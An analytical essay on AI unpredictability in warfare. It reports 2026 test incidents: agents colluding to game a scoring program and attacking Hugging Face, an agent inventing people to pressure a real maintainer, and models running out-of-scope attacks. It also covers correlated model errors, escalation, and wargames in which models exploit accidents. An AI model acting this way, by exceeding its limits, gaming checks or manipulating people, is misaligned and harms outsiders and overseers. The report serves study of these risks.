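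A recent case comes from hacking. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The testers had not planted a way in. They gave the model only an objective, and it did its own research and developed new techniques to reach it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

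The model was therefore reliable in that it succeeded every time, but both its success and its methods surprised the people who had built the test. They were partly responsible for the surprise, because a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test also had no human defenders, and the testers had switched off the model's safeguards.

### AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

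In 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond their assigned tasks in tests of hacking skill. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want. The tests were not military operations, and the testers had usually turned off safeguards that the public versions of the models have. But the tests provide far more detail about surprising machine behaviour than armed forces have published.

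The largest case began on 8 July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Some of the exercises were impossible because of errors their writers had not noticed. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) that roughly 1,200 of them made contact through a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

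Most of the joint work aimed to trick the program that scored the exercises, and the attack seems to have been an attempt to find out how that program worked. Within hours, the agents could produce the correct answers. They could have submitted these answers, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they were obtained. Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances, to gather information for the others. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments.

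Two of the causes described above seem to have combined here. The exercises were impossible, so cheating was the only way to get a good score, and contact with each other let the agents do things none could have managed alone. Testing the agents one at a time would probably have revealed some of the cheating but not how they organised themselves.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they missed a small part of the activity. The attack surprised even one of the investigators, a specialist in this kind of behaviour, who described her reaction in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

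AISI had its own incident in late July, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

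AISI thinks the agent did this to complete its task. In some runs a faulty instruction made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also went beyond the task's limits when the instruction was correct. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had assumed that models with safety training did not need telling. A human tester would have understood this without being told, just as the lieutenant at the broken bridge knew to ask about the neighbouring battalion. Armed forces also give orders that turn out to be impossible, so they have reason to study how agents respond to such orders.

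The unforeseen behaviour was not random. Anthropic later restarted the exercise many times from one point in the transcript. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The replays started after the agent's earlier attempts had failed, so they do not show how often a fresh run would lead to an attack. AISI also changed the agent's notes to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), this did not reduce the rate of attacks, and the model often agreed that an attack would be harmful before carrying on.

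Such serious cases appear to be rare. After finding four incidents in exercises built by one partner, Anthropic searched its records, used its own model Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, and found nothing else as severe. This could somewhat reassure an armed force, though a rare act by a weapon can matter more than one in a test.

In September AISI published results from a simulation it had designed to test for this behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such an attack. It often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it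 to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as approval.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results from an earlier test of two of the same models for a similar fault. That test used difficult or impossible tasks and was also run without the usual safeguards. The two tests rank the models in opposite order.

| Model | OpenAI's test: went beyond the authorised targets | AISI's test: completed an attack outside the exercise |
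|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The tests measured different things in different settings, so both sets of figures can be right. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have expected GPT-6 Astra to do well in AISI's simulation. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

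AISI's figures have a weakness too, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. AISI was able to design its simulation because earlier incidents had shown what to look for. It says that how to detect failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question.

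## Whether unpredictable machines are a military advantage

AISI looks for unforeseen behaviour so that developers can prevent it. An army that wants to surprise its enemies might see some value in a machine that nobody can predict. *War Without Fear*, a 2017 Breaking Defense report on a speech by Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, asked whether a military AI refined until its makers could predict it in testing would also be predictable to an enemy in battle. The article also quotes David Hanson, who ran a robotics company, as saying that some complex AI is valuable because it is surprising.

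### From surprise to unpredictable machines

The argument for unpredictable machines has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An army gains an advantage when it does something the enemy does not expect.
2. AI systems do things that no human expects.
3. Therefore, an army gains an advantage when its AI systems do things that no human expects.

The first premise is often true, provided that the army is ready to exploit the surprise.

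The second premise is true of some systems. AlphaGo's move 37 is the usual example, and armed forces have paid researchers to look for military equivalents. In 2020 DARPA launched Gamebreaker, a programme that used commercial war games such as *StarCraft II* to train AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI had to find imbalances in a game or ways to exploit its rules, and that DARPA hoped this would reveal strategies human commanders might overlook. GhostPlay, a project backed by a research centre of the German armed forces, simulates attacks on air defences. One AI might attack with a swarm of drones while another tries to improve the defence as the attack unfolds.

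Such systems can play millions of simulated games, more than any human has time for. Wood and colleagues write that the systems' unpredictability is part of their "allure" and also "a lurking danger".

But an unexpected move may be a bad one. A beginner at Go also plays moves that no expert expects, and usually loses. A commander cannot tell whether a move is brilliant or foolish from its strangeness.

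The argument is also logically flawed because "unexpected" changes meaning between the premises. The first premise concerns only what the enemy expects, but "no human" in the second includes the machine's own commander, the neighbouring units and the artillery, and the first premise gives no reason to think that surprising them helps. An action that surprises the commander also does not always surprise the enemy, as when the vehicles halted in front of a painted board, just as the enemy had planned.

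The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that an army gains an advantage when its AI finds a good move the enemy does not expect and its own side learns of it in time to prepare. This is a reason to want inventive machines, but not machines that surprise their own side in the field. Work seems to have wanted something similar. He expected surprise to become "endemic" because neither side would see the other's best AI until they fought. But he recommended testing American machines until officers were convinced that the machines would do what they expected, "reliably and repeatedly".

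This raises the question from 2017 again, since an enemy might be able to predict a machine that its own side has tested thoroughly. Wood points out that predictability depends on who is predicting. He can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing in his dog, Buddy, and knows which one means food is nearby, while a stranger sees only that the dog is sniffing. Soldiers who have trained with a robot vehicle for a year may similarly know what it will do at a river, but an enemy who has never seen it cross one has to guess.

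That advantage may disappear if the enemy captures a working vehicle and runs his own tests. The army can still be unpredictable by drawing lots, as it could against an enemy with a copy of its planning model.

### A game with two roads

Suppose an attacker can approach a town by a good road or a bad one, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. The table gives invented figures for the attacker's chance of success.

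| | Defender guards the good road | Defender guards the bad road |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes the good road | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Attacker takes the bad road | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The attacker wants the highest chance of success he can guarantee even if the defender knows his habits and responds as well as possible. If he always takes the same road, the defender will guard it, leaving him a chance of 0.2 on the good road or 0.1 on the bad one.

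He does much better by drawing lots. Let *p* be the probability that he takes the good road. His chance of success is then:

- 0.2*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.4*p* if the defender guards the good road
- 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p* if the defender guards the bad road

As *p* rises, the first figure falls and the second rises, so the attacker's guarantee is highest where they are equal. That happens at *p* = 5/12, where both are about 0.433.

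The attacker can choose a road by drawing lots the night before, tell his artillery and supply units which one he will use, and keep the result from the enemy. His own side then knows the plan, although nobody could have predicted it a day earlier.

Now suppose a robot vehicle leads the attack and has a fault that makes it take the other road one time in ten, without warning. When it does, the supporting units are in the wrong place, which halves the attack's chance of success.

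If the attacker always orders the vehicle to take the good road, the fault raises his chance of success very slightly, from 0.2 to 0.21. The defender still guards the good road. Nine times in ten the vehicle goes there and has a 0.2 chance of success. One time in ten it takes the unguarded bad road, where its chance is 0.3, half the usual 0.6. The total is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21.

If the attacker draws lots, the fault hurts him.

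| Attacker's orders | Guarantee if the vehicle obeys | Guarantee if it switches one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Always the good road | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| Good road with probability 5/12 | 0.433 | 0.408 |
| Best odds once he knows of the fault (about 0.407) | Does not apply | 0.412 |

Planned randomness therefore adds 0.233 to the guarantee of an attacker who used to be predictable, while the fault adds 0.01. Even if the vehicle disobeyed about 74% of the time, which is the most helpful rate for an attacker who always orders the good road, his guarantee would be only 0.27.

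Most of the harm comes from the lost support. If switching roads lost no support, an attacker who always ordered the good road would be guaranteed 0.24 with the original fault. One who drew lots could adjust his odds to get back to 0.433, but no higher. More randomness does not help because the defender already has nothing useful to predict.

An inventive machine could change the game by finding a third route. Suppose it discovers a disused railway that neither side had considered, and an attack along it has a 0.7 chance of success with support and 0.35 without. The attacker should take the railway if the software proposes it beforehand, because he can then arrange support. But if the vehicle drives off along it without warning, it will have no support, and his chance of success is worse than if it had followed the draw. He can also expect the defender to watch the railway after the first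 attack.

The game is very simple, and a real defender may know too little about the attacker's habits to exploit them. In that case even an attacker who always takes the good road may succeed more than 20% of the time. The game also leaves out the risk that an unplanned attack leads the enemy to escalate.

### Costs to the machine's own side

When a machine departs from the plan, the amount of support it loses depends on its task. A small scouting drone that picks its own route may cause its side almost no trouble. But if a vehicle clearing mines ahead of 30 tanks turns off the road, the tanks have to stop, follow it or risk driving into the minefield. A commander can reduce this danger by keeping other units well away from the machine. But those units then cannot use the ground around it and may be too far away to help if it finds a gap in the enemy's defences.

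Unpredictable machines also increase the risk of friendly fire. Soldiers recognise their own side partly by knowing where it should be. Electronic identification helps, but it can fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Gunners have even less reason to think a drone is theirs if it has left its planned route. The drone may also fire on friendly troops if it reaches an area where its map of their positions is out of date.

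Rare faults are more dangerous when every machine runs the same software. Suppose an attack needs at least seven of ten vehicles to reach a hill, and each has a 10% chance of getting lost. If they get lost independently, four or more will get lost, and the attack will fail, about 1.3% of the time. If all ten run the same software and get lost in the same circumstances, the attack will fail 10% of the time. The average number of lost vehicles is one in both cases, so testers who measured only the average would miss the difference.

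An army could give its vehicles different software, but it would then have to test, repair and learn to work with several kinds of machine. The vehicles might also coordinate less well with each other.

### Acting on a plan nobody understands

These drawbacks are much smaller when a surprising plan is first presented as a proposal, because the commander can prepare the rest of the force even without understanding why the plan should work. In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill of the US Army War College and Dustin Blair, an officer at US Army Cyber Command, argue that commanders may have to accept such plans.

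Some writers expect advanced AI to make some military judgements far better than people can, because it can examine many more possibilities and learn from simulated games without starting from human habits. They also think the more original its plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand quickly. Asking the system for an explanation may not help, since the explanation could be plausible but have little to do with its actual calculations, and nobody would have time to check it in battle. A commander must then either act on the advice without understanding it or reject it and perhaps lose to an enemy who accepts such advice.

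Hill and Blair compare this with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863. Grant planned to march deep into Confederate territory, cut his army off from its supply lines and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate Sherman thought the plan was reckless and said an enemy would gladly manoeuvre for a year to get Grant into such a position. Sherman followed his orders anyway, and Vicksburg fell.

The comparison with Vicksburg is weaker than it looks because Sherman understood Grant's plan and thought it was wrong, whereas a commander may be unable to follow a machine's reasoning. Sherman also knew Grant and had reason to trust him. Vicksburg is famous because the plan worked, but Nivelle's offensive of 1917 also had a confident author and sceptical colleagues, and it failed.

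Still, the dilemma does not depend on Vicksburg. Suppose an AI's strange plans succeed 60% of the time and the staff's ordinary plans 50%. A commander who rejects every plan he cannot understand will lose battles he could have won.

But the commander would first have to know that the 60% success rate is right. Distinguishing it from 50% takes about 200 trials by the usual statistical standards. A Go program can play 200 games quickly, but no commander fights 200 comparable battles. He has to rely on simulations, and a strange plan may succeed in a simulation because the simulation gets something wrong.

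Time pressure makes the dilemma harder, because a commander who spends an hour examining a plan may lose the opportunity it was meant to exploit. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 study by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, that simulated a crisis over Taiwan. Leaders in the exercise hesitated to act on the AI system's recommendations and took longer to decide because they questioned its logic. Whether that delay was a mistake depends on how good the recommendations were.

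### Trials of AI-made plans

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments in a series called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams built AI tools that produced possible plans, which military staffs call courses of action. The Air Force compared the results with those of people working without the tools, and has published some figures on the speed and quality of the AI's plans.

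Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports a claim that the tools in the first experiment made planning seven times faster without more mistakes. In the second experiment, held in the summer, participants had to match weapons and aircraft to targets. In the third, in September, participants were given broader problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship or moving aircraft whose base had been damaged.

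| | People without AI | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 2, quality | Used as the standard | "On par" with people, but not all plans were workable |
| DASH 3, speed | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| DASH 3, quality | 48% viable and tactically valid | 97% for the best tool |

The speed figures for DASH 2 mean that the software produced plans about 400 times as fast as people did. It is less clear how good the plans were. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, reports that the software was as accurate as people. But Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the experiment, told reporters that some of the plans were not completely viable. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting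 Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Breaking Defense points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

Henley adds that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. One flaw therefore caused at least about two thirds of that tool's errors. The same mistake can appear in many of the hundreds of plans a commander receives for one problem, even though he may feel that he has a wide choice.

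According to both accounts, the teams had only two weeks to build their software, so a finished product would probably make fewer errors of this kind.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports more impressive results from DASH 3 and quotes Col. John Ohlund, the officer in charge, describing the tools as "up to 90%" faster. That does not quite match the other figures, since cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves nearly two minutes, but the software was much faster by either measure.

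The quality figures warrant more caution, because they compare the best of several tools with the usual performance of people. Ohlund listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare. The planners also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual data.

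People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the best tool had reformatted the briefing's spreadsheets and rewritten its text so that the software could use them. A unit at the front may lack the time or data to do this. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) quotes an Army project manager as saying that computing power is almost unlimited for AI at the strategic level but is "an entirely different story" in a foxhole.

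However, the problems were new to the software too, and staffs in a real war also face unfamiliar problems under stress. The people tended to forget or misremember details of the briefing, but the best tools did not. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that software can help a hurried staff keep track of a lot of information. It does not show that AI plans better than an experienced staff working on a familiar problem.

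Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for use in operations. Producing courses of action was only one of 13 steps the Air Force lists for developing a plan that units can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, about 67% of plans would be free of errors after all 13 steps.

In May 2026 the Air Force began to test several steps together. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes an experiment in which one tool identified objects, another matched them with suitable weapons or other capabilities, and a third produced plans. A captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. The Air Force was still analysing the data in July, and Ohlund described only early trends in speed. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances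 AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* covers a later experiment that put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and collected data on the crew's workload.

These trials provide little evidence about the dilemma that Hill and Blair describe. A plan is viable if units could carry it out, even if it is obvious to the enemy. An evaluator who thought like Sherman might also have marked Grant's plan as tactically invalid. To find out whether AI produces useful surprises, the Air Force would need to test the AI's plans against skilled opponents who can react.

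### Trusting plans on which several systems agree

Hill and Blair propose a way to trust AI plans without understanding them, based on how artillery units check their calculations. Before a gun fires, two people or systems separately work out where to aim it, and the mission goes ahead only if their answers match closely enough. Hill and Blair would similarly give a problem to several independently developed AI systems. If the systems reach the same answer, the commander has some reason to trust it. If they disagree, people examine why.

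The value of agreement between systems depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose three systems judge whether a plan is sound, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose half of each system's errors come from a weakness that all three share. That weakness makes all three wrong together 5% of the time, and independent errors add very little.

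The shared weakness has just as large an effect on unanimous verdicts, raising the proportion that would be wrong from about one in 730, if errors were independent, to about one in 17.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed legal questions picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

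Buying models from different companies only partly reduces the errors they share. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An army could therefore buy systems that it wrongly believes are independent.

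Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of models is really worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is equivalent to:

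*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. Human judges scored 5.8 on the same material, so they shared fewer of their mistakes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten models, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. But the correlation was stronger among the most accurate models tested, including models from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but agreement between them may not be much more informative.

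None of these researchers tested military plans. Kohli's sample also deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, so the models might do better on clearer questions. Military systems could be more independent than these models if their designs differ enough, or less independent, since many would learn from the same doctrine, exercises and intelligence reports.

Agreement among models is still some evidence that an answer is right. In Kohli's main test the whole panel was right 72% of the time, but when all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. The models were unanimous on only 319 of the 1,000 questions. A commander who relied only on unanimous answers would have accepted 29 wrong ones and had to send the other 681 questions to people,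 which would remove much of the speed that Hill and Blair want to preserve.

Disagreement between models can be a useful warning that at least one is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, another model was nearly always right. Even so, a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

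Artillery crews can see where a shell lands and correct their aim, and Hill and Blair mention this practice as a model for learning from disagreement. But a commander usually finds out who was right about a battle plan only after he has committed his troops.

The proposal also works against its own purpose. Hill and Blair want commanders to be able to use plans as original as Grant's, but the more original a plan is, the less likely other systems are to come up with it. Two gun crews should agree because the distance to the target and the weight of the shell determine the right answer. A battle may have many good plans, and the one that every system chooses is likely to be fairly obvious, so an enemy with similar models could predict it.

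An army could avoid part of this problem by having one system invent the plan and the others only judge it. The judges might still reject a good plan because it looks strange to all of them, or approve a bad one because they all received the same false information. For example, if every system relied on the same radar reports, all of them might recommend attacking the fake destroyer that Phelps imagined.

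*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to combining models. It argues that doing so improves accuracy to the extent that the models' errors differ, because independent errors split the votes among different wrong answers, while correct votes go to the same answer. Errors that all the models share limit this improvement, and researchers have to measure that limit separately for each subject. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new cases.

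For an army, this would mean testing the panel on past exercises with known outcomes and counting how often its members fail together. The army could then replace a model that repeats another's mistakes with a different kind of check, such as a conventional combat simulation or a small human team with its own sources of information.

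## How unforeseen machine actions affect escalation

Testing AI systems on past exercises may help an army judge whether its plans would defeat the enemy's forces, but it reveals little about how the enemy's government would interpret those plans. When two armies are already fighting, a drone that hits the wrong bridge usually changes little. In a crisis short of war, the same strike may cause escalation, an increase in the intensity or extent of a conflict. Governments treat each other's military actions as signals of intent, and they can seldom tell whether one was deliberate or accidental.

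This problem is older than AI. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers took this for a deliberate step by Moscow, but Soviet officers on the island had fired without Moscow's approval. The Americans had planned to bomb the launch site if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy decided to wait.

In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile, which landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. India publicly admitted the launch two days later, at first blaming a technical malfunction, and later dismissed three officers for not following procedure. Pakistan did not retaliate, but the two countries were not in a crisis at the time, and the missile killed nobody.

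A government that attacks on purpose has a reason to blame a malfunction, so its rival may not believe that explanation even when it is true. AI makes the excuse more plausible whether or not it is true. AI may also delay the explanation, because the machine's owners first have to find out what it did, as OpenAI had to after July's attack on Hugging Face.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

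Some strategists have argued that uncertainty about one's own actions can be useful. A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute is hard to believe, because the war would probably destroy the country making it too. Schelling (1980) suggested a more believable threat in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A government can threaten to do something that might lead to war, such as sending troops into a disputed city, after which it would only partly control what happened next.

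History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Schelling's illustration of two climbers, roped together, arguing at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since the rope would pull both down. But one can move closer to the edge, where somebody might slip, and the other may then give in.

In the related "madman" argument, the uncertainty is about the leader's state of mind. If opponents think a leader is irrational enough to carry out a ruinous threat, they may give way. President Nixon tried something like this in October 1969, when he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert. He hoped the Soviet Union would notice and press North Vietnam to make peace, but historians have found no sign that the alert changed Soviet policy on the war.

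The Cuban crisis is better evidence for Schelling's version. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw his missiles the day after his officers shot down the U-2, and fear of losing control of events seems to have influenced him. But Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. The political scientist Roseanne McManus compared leaders' reputations for madness with how their disputes turned out. She found that such a reputation weakens deterrence in general and sometimes hurts a leader in a crisis, though it may help under certain conditions.

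Automation may make nuclear threats more credible, since no frightened human can call off an automated attack. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that reducing human control may have this effect.

### A risk the threatener cannot stop

The threat made by Schelling's climber works only because he can step back from the edge, since the other climber gives in to make the danger go away. If the first climber is so drunk that he will stumble about at the edge whatever anyone says, his partner gains nothing by giving in.

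In an invented example, a government would lose 5 units by giving way and 100 units in a war. Its rival has created a 10% chance of war if the government resists.

| Chance of war if it gives way | Expected cost of resisting | Expected cost of giving way | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 | Give way |
| 4% | 10 | 9 | Give way |
| 10% | 10 | 15 | Resist |

Let *r* be the chance of war if the government resists, *s* the chance if it gives way, *W* the loss from war and *C* the loss from giving way. The government expects to lose less by giving way only if (*r* − *s*)*W* is greater than *C*. A large risk of war therefore puts no pressure on the government to give way unless giving way would remove enough of that risk.

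A swarm of drones that occasionally attacks for reasons nobody understands may attack even after the opponent has yielded. Its owner could still use it as a threat if he could recall it and the opponent could see it leave. But he might lose radio contact, and the opponent cannot inspect the swarm's software to check that a recall order would work.

If the risk will continue anyway, the opponent has a reason to destroy the swarm first. Schelling illustrated this danger with the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to.

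Deterrence by risk therefore needs a machine that does what its owner wants, including stopping. Chance can help the owner only if he controls when it begins and ends, as an attacker does when he draws lots to choose his route.

### Escalation at machine speed

Two automated systems can also escalate a crisis before anyone decides to make a threat. In a hypothetical case, two countries keep unmanned patrol boats near a disputed reef.

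| Time | Event | Rule in the software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A steering fault turns Boat A towards Boat B | None |
| 2 seconds | Boat B points its targeting radar at Boat A | Track anything that approaches fast |
| 3 seconds | Boat A jams the radar | Treat targeting radar as preparation for an attack |
| 5 seconds | Boat B fires at the source of the jamming | Treat jamming as the start of an attack |
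| 7 seconds | Two boats near Boat A fire at Boat B | Defend any friendly boat under fire |
| 4 minutes | Duty officers in both countries read the first report | None |

Each rule looks defensive, and only the first event was a malfunction. The escalation comes from how the rules interact, much as two booksellers' programs once drove up the price of a biology book. Neither navy could have tested the rules together beforehand, because each had only its own half of the software. The officers then have to decide what to do when boats are already sinking and their records appear to show that the other side started the fighting.

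Requiring a human to approve every shot breaks the escalation loop, but a navy that adopts this rule may lose boats to a real attack. Escalation also depends heavily on what the navy's rules count as hostile intent.

Writers on this danger usually compare it with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. American regulators traced the crash largely to a fund's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders' programs began passing contracts back and forth, over 27,000 of them in 14 seconds. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The exchange's software then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Researchers still dispute how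 much blame the fund deserves.

The crash shows that automated systems can interact harmfully in seconds, even when each follows its instructions. But the exchanges could halt all the traders at once, and later cancelled thousands of the worst trades. Two navies have no common authority that could halt their systems, and the loss of a ship can't be reversed.

In other respects, the comparison with automated trading exaggerates the danger. Trading programs interact millions of times a day, while rival patrol boats may rarely come close to each other. Boats and missiles also take time to move, and ammunition eventually runs out. Cyber operations are more like the market, because software can act against distant targets without moving anything. No war is publicly known to have started through a loop of this kind.

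### Early wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt to study the problem with human players, a RAND wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to signal resolve. This resembles brinkmanship, in which one side raises the risk of disaster for both to put pressure on the other.

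Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. A single game can show how something might happen but not how often, and the team recommended playing more scenarios. In an article on nuclear strategy from the same period, Johnson went further, arguing that AI decision support would be "fundamentally destabilizing" because it would replace human empathy and critical thinking. This argument was theoretical and came before anyone could test modern language models in a crisis.

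In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations interacting over 14 turns, each representing a day. One language model controlled all eight nations in each run, and the researchers compared five models. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. A separate model described the consequences. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

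All five models showed some escalation, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Most escalated even when the simulation started from a neutral scenario. The nations they controlled tended to begin arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old, and one of the models had not received the usual safety training. The study also had no human players for comparison. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reported that two simple interventions substantially reduced escalation in the same game without retraining. This weakens the case for banning such models, but it also suggests that their behaviour depends heavily on their setup.

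### Crises with newer models

Payne, of King's College London, had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

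The game included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just a signal, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit them. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that an accident had probably made its rival overestimate its willingness to take risks, and that it could use this to hold territory.

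Full-scale nuclear attacks occurred three times, and Gemini chose one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had picked a lesser action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum, which its rival could not have known. Some of the paper's footnotes record these attacks as GPT-5.2's choices, so even a careful observer with all the data can mistake an accident for a deliberate choice.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. This figure may be slightly high, because the category seems to include every action above a certain level, and two of those are only threats. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After one side used nuclear weapons, the other reduced its level of force only 14% or 18% of the time (the paper gives both figures in different places).

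The games offer little support for the madman argument. Gemini often described its unpredictability as an asset, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time. It won four of its 12 games against the other models, the worst record of the three. GPT-5.2 did better by being predictable at first. It was usually restrained in its four open-ended games against the others and lost them all, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its rivals sometimes cited its record of restraint just before it escalated sharply.

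These results depend partly on the game's rules. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. In one scenario, the models were told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Escalating under those instructions was to some extent the correct way to play.

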